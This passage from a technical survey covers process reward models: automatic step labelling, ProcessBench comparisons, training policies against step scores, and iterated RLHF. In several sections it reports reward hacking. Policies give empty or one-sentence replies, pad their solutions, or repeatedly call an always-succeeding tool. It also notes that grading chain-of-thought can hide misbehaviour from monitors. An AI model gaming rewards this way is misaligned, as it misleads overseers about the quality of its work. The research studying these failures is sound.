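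| Correct, on a hard problem | 66% | 5% | 9% |

Here the filter is much better than completions but still worse than the judge alone. On easier steps, where completions are reliable, it can also remove the judge's mistakes. Together, these effects would explain why the filtered data did about as well as the judge's full set. The filter can't catch a mistake that both methods make, such as accepting a flawed step that leads to the right answer. It also doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, because both methods have to label every solution before the filter can compare them, but it does let the PRM train on less data.

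In a larger run, the filter reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels make good and bad steps harder to tell apart, because many correct steps get a value below 1.

The team's released PRMs, trained on filtered hard labels, had an average F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored 67.6 in best-of-8, higher than majority voting. When a solution had the right answer but a wrong step, it located the mistake in 68 percent of the MATH cases and 56 percent of the Omni-MATH cases. A PRM of the same size trained on Math-Shepherd labels did so in 10 percent and 1 percent.

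### Trained PRMs against general models

A general language model can do the same job without special training if prompted to check a solution step by step. The table compares such judges with trained PRMs on ProcessBench, using results from Zheng and colleagues (December 2024) and Zhang and colleagues (January 2025).

| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | Trained PRM | 31.5 |
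| Qwen2.5-Math PRM800K, 7B | Trained PRM | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted judge, reasoning model | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Trained PRM | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Trained PRM | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted judge, reasoning model | 87.9 |

The best judge was almost 10 points ahead of the best PRM. Reasoning models have an advantage because they can work through a step at length before judging it, while an ordinary PRM scores it directly. OpenAI's o1-mini dates from 2024 and much stronger reasoning models have followed, so the gap has probably grown. Progress among trained PRMs looks slower. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), a new training method beat Qwen's PRM on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but Qwen's PRM still had the best overall result in the comparison.

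PRMs remain attractive because they take little compute to run, whereas QwQ's score in the table comes from a vote over eight written critiques of each solution. QwQ was also no better than the 7-billion-parameter PRM at choosing answers. It scored the same 67.6 when Zhang and colleagues had it pick the best of eight solutions through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons.

### Scoring progress instead of correctness

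Completions are a poor test of correctness, but the chance of success can be a useful target in its own right. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose scoring a step by how much it changes that chance:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

A wrong step that lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 20 percent has a progress of −0.40, but its hard label from eight completions would probably be "good". A correct step that leaves the chance at 5 percent has a progress of 0, but its hard label would probably be "bad".

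The difference matters in a search that keeps only a few partial solutions at a time. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by the chance of success alone favors the first step, even though it made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of the progress to the chance of success. If that multiple is 1, the first step scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70.

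The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate model, which they call the prover. Measuring progress with the policy itself would add no information in reinforcement learning, because the policy gradient already weights each step by its effect on the policy's own chance of success.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong, because progress is close to zero if it fails from every step or succeeds from every step. For example, suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5 to 10 percent, and the prover is the same policy with K attempts and a perfect check of the answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 19 to 34 percent, a progress of 0.16. With K = 100, it rises from 99.4 to almost 100 percent, a progress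 of only 0.006. Setlur and colleagues also found in experiments that provers with K somewhat above 1 worked best. A prover weaker than the policy can also help if it succeeds from some of the policy's steps and not from others.

They trained PRMs to predict progress and used them to guide a search with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. With the same compute, this search was more than 8 percent more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions. The comparison doesn't show how a PRM trained on progress would do against one trained on correctness.

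Small amounts of progress are hard to measure. If the chance of success is near one half, it takes about 200 completions before the step and 200 after it just to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.05. Training a PRM on many steps averages out some of this noise. Progress is also the wrong measure of whether an argument is valid. Setlur and colleagues accept this, since they think a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer.

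A PRM that is good at finding mistakes may likewise be a poor guide for search. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) found that Qwen's PRM estimated the chance of success poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Tree search guided by it used more compute than best-of-n and was not significantly better. They tested only 23 problems, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

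### Labels without known answers

Labelling steps from completions requires a known answer, which many problems lack. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used repeated checks by a model instead. For 8,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 separate verifications of every solution. A majority vote over the 16 verdicts decided each step's label. The researchers then used one verification that matched the majority on every step as a training example.

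PRMs trained on these labels reached an average F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, up from 63.9 with a single verification per solution. When the verifier made one attempt but could see the correct answer, the F1 was 66.4. Rahman and colleagues think seeing the answer biased the verifier, which tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. The 1.1-point advantage of repeated checking is small, so it is safer to conclude that repeated checking can make up for not having the answer. Qwen's PRM, trained on filtered labels that used known answers, scored higher (73.5) with half as many parameters.

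The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. A single verification matched their labels on 76 percent of steps, and the majority vote matched on 89 percent. If the verifier's mistakes were independent across attempts, a majority vote over 16 attempts would be right about 98 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that the verifier misjudges some steps in most of its attempts, much as the members of an ensemble share errors, although some of the human labels could also be wrong.

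Voting can help even without a stronger verifier. With a 14-billion-parameter verifier, the same size as the PRM and the model that wrote the solutions, it raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

These PRMs are generative, meaning they write their verdicts as text instead of producing a number from a separate output layer. Rahman and colleagues trained one version to write only the verdicts and another to explain each verdict first. The explaining version scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, slightly below the verdict-only version's 67.5, although explanations seem to help reasoning models. The explaining version was clearly better as a reward for training a policy. Rahman and colleagues started from a model that was not trained for long reasoning and did not compare their PRMs with reasoning models used as judges, so their result doesn't show how well a PRM that explains its verdicts could do.

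### Step labels outside mathematics

Almost all the evidence on automatic step labels comes from mathematics. Completion labels should carry over most easily to programming, where running tests can replace checking an answer. In their August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues describe mathematics and code as areas where automatic checks work well. They note that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks may have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context or long-term consequences.

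Agent tasks are also harder to label in practice, because estimating the chance of success from the middle of a task requires restarting from that point many times. Restarting is easy with a written solution and feasible with a simulated website, but an agent can't unsend an email to try again.

Repeated verification doesn't require restarts or known answers, so it could in principle label steps in almost any kind of work. Rahman and colleagues propose extending it to science, formal proofs, code and open-ended tasks, but they tested only mathematics. Their evidence that the labels are good also depends on ProcessBench, where experts could agree on the first mistake. In a legal argument or a business plan, competent people may disagree about whether a step is wrong, and a majority of verifications would then reflect the verifier's preferences.

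## Training a policy against step scores

Most of the evidence for PRMs comes from using them to choose among finished solutions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it can move the policy much further than best-of-n does. After training, the policy may often write responses that it would almost never have written at the start and that no labeller ever judged.

A PRM also gives the policy more scores to exploit, one for every step. The training algorithm has to turn these scores into a reward, and if it adds them up, a response can get a higher reward just by having more steps.

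### High scores without right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. The reward came only from a PRM. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and took its score for the last step as the reward. The other used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which looks for the first mistake, and took the lowest step score.

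With Skywork's PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The two policies got their high scores in different ways. The one trained against Skywork's PRM wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. The one trained against Qwen's PRM answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that checks for mistakes scores it highly.

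AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3 to 4 percent means about one solved problem, and a policy this small solves hardly any of them before training. Without a comparison run that rewarded correct answers, we can't tell how much a better reward would have improved accuracy. The experiment does show that the PRM scores rose almost to their maximum with no matching rise in accuracy.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what Skywork's PRM had rewarded by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The problems came from AIME 2025, which was not used in training. The starting policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641 before rephrasing and 0.472 after. About 43 percent of the gain (0.169 out of 0.395) therefore depended on wording. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't show better reasoning,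 since the trained policy still got nearly every training problem wrong.

An earlier test had shown little sign of this weakness. Tiwari and colleagues edited thousands of ProcessBench solutions in eight ways and recorded how much the scores from 7-billion-parameter versions of both PRMs changed. The first four edits in the table leave the reasoning intact, so the score should stay the same. The last four damage the reasoning or its match with the question, so the score should fall.

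| Edit | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adding words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cutting words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless edits barely changed either PRM's scores. Changed numbers and false assumptions had a strong effect on the scores from Qwen's PRM, though many solutions with a false assumption kept their high scores. Both kinds of edit had less effect on the scores from Skywork's PRM. The results for swapped questions are hard to interpret because the paper's text describes Skywork's PRM as reliable at catching them and Qwen's as mostly missing them, but the average score dropped more for Qwen's.

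In the training run with Skywork's PRM, the policy gained much from style, although the top half of the table suggests that it couldn't. Some of the difference may come from size, because the policy trained against a smaller Skywork model than the one in the table. But the edits also cover only the wordings that a language model produced, whereas training keeps whatever wording scores best.

A third test used an automated search to find text strings that raise the score of a wrong solution. One string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight wrong solutions that had not been used in the search. The search had little success against the larger Skywork PRM and none against Qwen's. But the policy trained against Qwen's PRM collapsed completely, so resistance to this kind of search doesn't show that a PRM is safe to train against.

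### Adding up the steps or taking the worst

Suppose a policy writes a three-step solution with a doubtful last step, then adds five steps that restate the question or repeat earlier results. These extra steps are true but useless, and the PRM scores each one 0.9. The table compares the original and padded versions with a sound solution.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
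| Doubtful | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| Doubtful, with padding | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, then five of 0.9 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| Sound | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, padding triples it, and the padded solution gets more than twice the reward of the sound one. Padding doesn't change the minimum, because adding good steps leaves the lowest score the same. It does raise the average, but not enough to put the padded solution above the sound one. *rePIRL*, a method from February 2026 that learns a PRM from expert solutions, limits reward hacking by using the average instead of the sum when it trains the PRM. Sums also accumulate scoring errors, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out. If a PRM overrates every step by 0.1, the total for a 20-step solution is 2 points too high.

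A policy can exploit even a tiny reward per step. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent learned to make slides with a reward that included 0.01 for each successful tool call. One tool, for reviewing the slides, always returned success, while the tools that did useful work could fail and lower the reward. The agent learned to call the review tool repeatedly and made no slides. Its average reward rose from about −0.9 to −0.1, so the training curve looked like steady improvement.

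Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested the sum against the minimum in mathematics. A policy gradient needs a separate credit for each step, which determines how strongly training makes that step more or less probable. The usual credit for step t of an n-step solution is the sum of the scores from there on:

credit(t) = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n.

Cheng and colleagues replace it with

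credit(t) = the lowest of r_t, …, r_n for steps up to and including the worst one, and 0 for later steps.

In the padded example, each of the first three steps gets a credit of 0.4 and the five padding steps get nothing. The algorithm then compares these credits with those of other solutions to the same problem. To avoid rewriting existing training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and add up the results as usual. Low scores get nearly all the weight, so the total is close to the minimum. Padding raises the total in the example only from 0.41 to 0.42.

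In one experiment, researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they assigned credit by summing step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. The policy learned to write steps that plan a solution, which the PRM scored highly, and to leave out the solution. By training step 80, its average on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training.

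Minimum credit worked much better. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests. "Answer checks" means a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

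The PRM alone did about as well as answer checks, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30 percent of the training steps. The mixture scored highest for all three policies. Its largest gain, 53.3 against 48.3, was for the Qwen2.5-Math 7B policy, but nearly all of that came from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. On the other four tests, the three ways of training that policy averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. For the other two policies, the mixture was still about 3.5 points ahead of answer checks without AMC23, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the headline figure.

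These are also the scores of the best checkpoint from each run, which matters most for the PRM-only column because the policy eventually learned to exploit the PRM in every PRM-only experiment. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in most detail, the PRM's reward went up and the share of correct answers dropped sharply around step 270. A developer without known answers would have trouble telling when to stop training.

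By then, the policy was writing replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM scores a response from left to right, so a step's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. A harmless opening line gets a high score, and if the response ends there, that score is also the minimum. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited Qwen's PRM in essentially the same way. Using the minimum as the reward removes the incentive to pad responses but encourages the policy to say very little.

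Qwen's PRM is much better at finding mistakes than the one Cheng and colleagues trained (an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5), yet the policy exploited Qwen's PRM sooner. Accuracy at finding mistakes therefore doesn't seem to prevent this failure. The difficulty of the problems may have contributed. When a policy can hardly solve any of its training problems, an honest attempt usually contains a mistake and scores badly, so the policy gains more by giving an empty reply.

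An answer check gives no reward to an empty reply, which is why a few known answers kept training stable. Answer checks don't prevent every collapse, however. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward while keeping the answer checks, the policy started to write long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer. Accuracy collapsed within five training steps of the first such solutions.

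### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping is a way to add rewards for individual steps without changing which policy is best. It starts with a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every partial response. The potential could be an estimate of the chance of success from that point. The bonus for a step is the change it makes:

bonus = Φ(text after the step) − Φ(text before the step).

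When the bonuses for a whole response are added up, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

total bonus = Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt).

If the potential of every finished response is set to 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(prompt), whatever the policy wrote. Suppose the potential is 0.3 for the prompt and rises to 0.6 after a good first step. If the second step is a mistake that lowers it to 0.2 and the response then ends, the bonuses are 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. If the policy instead follows the first step with two padding steps that leave the potential at 0.6 and then stops, the bonuses are 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.6. Both sets add up to −0.3. All responses to a prompt get the same total bonus, so the policy that was best under the original reward is still best, with or without a KL penalty.

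This guarantee holds only if training keeps the original reward, because the bonuses alone favour no response over any other. The potential must be a function of only the prompt and the text so far, and that function must not change while the policy writes a response. Every finished response must have the same potential, including those cut off at the length limit. If the algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the bonus must be γΦ(after) − Φ(before). Clipping the bonuses, or rescaling them separately from the original reward, can also stop them from cancelling out.

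Ordinary PRM scores don't meet these conditions, because the scores don't cancel when summed. Setlur and colleagues' progress measure has the right form, because it subtracts the chance of success before a step from the chance after it. But if a PRM also supplies the potential of the finished response, the total bonus is the PRM's last score minus a constant. The Skywork run used that last score as its reward, and the policy learned to exploit it.

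The guarantee also limits what the policy can learn from the bonuses. From any point on, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ(text so far), which doesn't depend on what the policy writes next. If the algorithm credits each step with the undiscounted sum of all the rewards that follow, the bonuses only shift the baseline against which it compares the outcome. This can make training less noisy and therefore faster, but it adds no information about which responses are good. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so training may still fail to find that policy.

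### Step scores learned from final answers

Cheng and colleagues kept their PRM fixed, so the policy could drift away from the solutions the PRM had learned from. Updating a PRM during training takes a lot of labor if people have to label each step, or a lot of compute if a model has to complete every solution many times. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that needs no step labels. It came out when leading reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were being trained with answer checks instead of PRMs.

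PRIME defines the score of a whole response as

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the starting policy and π_φ is a second language model that serves as the PRM. DPO uses the same formula, but there the policy plays the part of π_φ. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

score of token t = β log [π_φ(y_t | x and earlier tokens) / π₀(y_t | x and earlier tokens)].

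Training pushes σ(r(y)) toward 1 for responses with a correct answer and toward 0 for the rest. This requires only one label per response, but the trained model scores every token. With β = 0.05, the value Cui and colleagues used, a step 50 times as probable under π_φ as under π₀ adds about 0.2 to the score, and the reverse ratio subtracts the same amount. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had introduced this kind of PRM for selecting solutions, and found that further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it.

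In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts. A program checks the answers to mathematics problems and runs tests on code. PRIME updates the PRM on these results, scores each token with the updated PRM, and trains the policy on the token scores and the check results together. The PRM therefore keeps learning from the policy's newest responses at little extra labelling cost. (Retraining an ordinary reward model on fresh human judgements is more expensive, and the next section covers it.)

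Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B model that averaged 28.8 percent on seven tests of mathematics and programming. After 240 steps, PRIME raised the average to 41.0 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for training on the checks alone. PRIME also needed about 40 percent as many samples to reach the same reward on the training problems, and its final reward was 6.9 percent higher. After 592 steps, its test average was 43.9 percent.

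Cui and colleagues found that a PRM they had trained beforehand did worse when they kept it fixed than when they updated it along with the policy. The best results came from a PRM that began as a copy of the starting policy, with no earlier training as a reward model.

The size of PRIME's advantage is less certain than its direction. Test averages fluctuated during training, and PRIME scored 36.8 at step 80, 36.5 at step 160 and 41.0 at step 240, so a comparison at a single step could easily be off by a few points. On the five mathematics tests in the set, PRIME's scores after 592 steps average 48.9, almost the same as the 48.3 that Cheng and colleagues report for their own policy trained only on answer checks. This comparison is also imprecise, because the two policies shared a base model but differed in training data and in training before reinforcement learning, and each team ran its own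 tests.

PRIME also needs a reliable check for every training response, though it makes better use of the resulting reward by estimating which parts of a response deserve credit. Its token scores add up to the PRM's score for the whole response. That total varies between responses, so potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply. If PRIME resists reward hacking, the constant updates to the PRM and the outcome reward are more likely reasons.

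### Fading the step rewards out

A simpler precaution is to use step rewards early in training and then remove them. In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu tried this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with an agent that edits film trailers, built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Each task was to select shots, put them in order, trim them, or add sound and transitions to a finished sequence. The last task, called Fine Cut, was the longest, averaging 65 turns even after training on outcomes alone, while the others took between 32 and 38.

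The outcome reward came from fixed rules for the first two tasks, from rules and a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge for trimming, and from the judge alone for Fine Cut. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn as +1 for real progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error. The training algorithm compared each turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, multiplied the result by a weight λ, and added it to the outcome credit.

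Zhao and colleagues compared three versions, each trained for 50 updates. The first used only the outcome. The second kept λ at 0.5 throughout. The third kept λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowered it to zero over the next ten, and used only the outcome for the last 20.

| Result on 81 test tasks | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Faded λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
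| Average score, Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on inspecting footage and gathering evidence, and in 44 percent of attempts it ran out of its allowance before finishing. The judge's instructions may be the cause. The judge is told to award a point for new relevant information but none for routine file operations, so another look at the footage could score better than saving the finished edit. Adding up the scores can't be the cause, since each turn's score affected only the credit for that turn.

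Fading the weight out prevented most of this. Its advantage over never using process rewards depended on the task. On the three shorter tasks, the average was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 with the outcome alone. A difference of 0.009 on 55 test tasks is too small to count as an improvement, especially since fading did slightly worse on two of the three and better only at putting shots in order. Each version was also trained only once. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests four times, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training.

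The gain on Fine Cut, from 0.201 to 0.293, accounts for most of the overall difference. A plausible reason is that good and bad turns were more evenly mixed in this task than in the others. The judge rated 17 percent of the untrained agent's turns as good and 36 percent as bad. A process reward can distinguish between these turns, while an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

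Still, this result rests on 26 test tasks from six films. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and the right time could differ for another task. Fine Cut is also the only task whose score came entirely from a Gemini judge. The process reward came from a different Gemini model, and if the two models tend to score the same things highly, the agent could have learned to produce whatever raises both scores.

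Rewarding written reasoning may also make it a less reliable record of how a model reached its answer because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues, it can contain signs of misbehaviour that training would penalize in the final output. OpenAI aims to hide this reasoning from automated graders, but has reported that they accidentally saw it during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research discusses this report in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

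## Retraining the reward model in rounds

PRIME could keep its process reward model up to date because a program checked every new answer. When quality depends on human judgement, a reward model can learn about new kinds of responses only from new labels. Iterated RLHF collects these labels in rounds. People compare responses from the current policy, developers retrain the reward model on the comparisons, and PPO optimizes the policy again.

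Retraining in rounds is meant to address distribution shift, a difference between the responses a reward model was trained on and the ones it later scores. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses is a certain kind of bad answer. A thousand comparisons contain 2,000 responses, so there is about an 82 percent chance that none is of this kind. If the reward model overrates such answers by one point and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by e^10, so they make up about 69 percent of its responses. A second thousand comparisons, drawn from this policy, would contain nearly 1,400 of them.

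New labels help less once the policy shows a fault in almost every response, because the reward model learns most directly about a fault from pairs in which only one response has it. If the policy gives the bad answer 69 percent of the time, about 43 percent of pairs are of this kind. If it gave the bad answer 99.9 percent of the time, only about two pairs in a thousand would be.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces repeated retraining of the reward model to a 2022 Anthropic paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. Bai's team found that its reward model was poorly calibrated among high-scoring responses and attributed this to a lack of data in that range. In each round, the team retrained the reward model on new comparisons and restarted the policy from the supervised model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier,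 Bach and Jordan, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 2 and Google's first Gemini models, both from 2023, among later examples.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

To measure what retraining achieves, Wolf and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. Each round had five steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
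2. The gold model labels the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers choose which rounds' comparisons to use and train a new proxy on them, always starting from the same pretrained network.
4. They choose whether to use the new proxy alone as the reward or combine it with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting policy and train it with PPO for 6,000 steps.

Each combination of choices ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds in all but one case, which had four. The KL penalty of 0.0001 per nat barely limited how far the policy could drift, since a policy that had moved 200 nats lost only 0.02 points.

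| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round; a sample of 1,000 from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward | Latest proxy; mean or minimum of all proxies; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller proxies |
| Starting policy | Original supervised model; a blend of old and new; latest policy | The original was safest |

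In the first round, the gold score fell sharply beyond about 200 nats and became negative. The policy restarted from the original model each round, and by the fourth round the score stayed positive at that distance whichever comparisons the proxy had trained on. Proxies trained on all the comparisons pooled together led most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and they were already ahead in the second round.

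Part of that lead probably comes from having more data. A pooled proxy trains on 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, while the other two options stay at 1,000. In the original gold-model experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, so the first-round proxy here may have been very weak.

Fresh data also seems to help. A proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round proxy, which was trained on the same number. The study has no run with 4,000 comparisons collected at once from the starting policy, so it can't show how much better four rounds are than one large one.

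At the smaller size, neither averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum of the scores improved considerably, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling the data. Pooling takes more computation because each new reward model trains on a larger dataset. Over four rounds, this adds up to a total of 10,000 comparisons per training pass instead of 4,000.

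### Where to restart the policy

Going back to the original supervised model discards the optimization from earlier rounds. To keep some of it, Wolf and colleagues tried a blend of model parameters:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · optimized policy.

With η = 1, training continues from the latest policy, and with η = 0 it always returns to the original.

Continuing from the latest policy failed. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimization had also made its responses less varied, which left PPO fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending brought steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. It worked better with the larger proxies, and Wolf and colleagues think that with more rounds it might match restarting.

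Even the safest version left some overoptimization after four rounds, and most versions gained little after the third. The average proxy and gold scores grew closer from round to round, but averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. The researchers therefore put both sets of scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy was far from its starting point, most quickly in the first round. (This statistic can miss some errors, since two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still disagree about which responses deserve the high ones.)

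More rounds of retraining do not necessarily produce a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when developers optimize a policy against it and retrain it on the results. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem that guarantees steady progress toward a stable reward model if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally breaks that condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

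### How the loop can reinforce errors

Gauthier and colleagues (May 2026) argue that retraining can make errors worse because the policy produces the reward model's next training data. Suppose a reward model overrates some responses and the policy learns to favor them. Retraining on new labels lowers those scores, but a reward model with limited capacity may fit the labels by overrating other responses, which the policy then learns to favor. They call it "alignment collapse" when this cycle takes the policy increasingly far from what people want.

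They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by choosing what to write, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on it. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's, the policy's objective J (its average score minus the KL penalty) changes with θ in two ways:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ).

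The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the effect of the policy's responses on the retrained reward model, and thus on future scores. PPO and similar algorithms leave out the second term.

The second term depends on how far retraining shifts φ. Retraining ends where the slope of the reward model's loss is zero. If a response y becomes slightly more common in the data, the minimum moves in proportion to

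I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y),

where ∇ℓ(y) is the slope of the loss on that response and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Statisticians call I(y) an influence function. With ḡ for the average slope of the policy's scores with respect to φ, the full gradient is the same as an ordinary policy gradient for the effective reward

effective reward = r(y) + ḡ · I(y).

So a response earns its current score plus a term for how much training on it would raise the policy's scores in general.

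Gauthier and colleagues call a policy that optimizes this reward self-correcting, because it avoids responses that would score lower after the next round of labelling. Their formula doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, because its objective is still the reward model's score, not true quality. Suppose a reward model has a single weight and scores long answers 0.5 and short ones −0.5. The policy writes almost only long answers, which have a true quality of 0.5, but it could also write a short answer of quality −2. Training on that answer would lower the reward model's score for short answers and, because the model has only one weight, raise its score for long ones. In this example H is 1 and the extra term is +1.5, so the bad short answer has an effective reward of 1.0, twice that of a good long one.

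### Foresighted policy optimization

The exact term is too expensive to compute for a language model, because H has a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore simplify it in their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO). They leave out H and count only a response's influence on its own score. For a reward model trained by squared error on the true quality U, the correction becomes

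−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the score's slope with respect to φ. An overrated response loses reward and an underrated one gains. This version also removes the perverse incentive in the example, where it lowers the reward of the short answer to −2.

FPO multiplies the correction by a weight γ and adds it to the score. If c stands for γ‖∇r‖², the result is

(1 − c) · r + c · U,

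which is a mixture of the score and the true quality. A policy that can optimize true quality directly should do well, so success with this version is weak evidence for the theory. In the simplest simulation, which has a linear reward model, the settings give true quality a weight of 1.2 and the score a weight of −0.2 at the best possible response.

U is not available in real training, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered a response's score from 2.0 to 1.8, the response was probably overrated and may still be. For reward models trained on comparisons, they use the change in the gap between two responses' scores.

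They tested both versions on a policy built from Llama 3.2 1B. In place of human judges, they used a frozen copy of the same model, which rated each response by the probability it assigned to the text. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short responses to one prompt, and the program picked the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. The simulated judge compared that response with a reference answer. They then trained the reward model on the result and trained the policy to imitate the response. Afterward, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions.

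| Version of FPO, against ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
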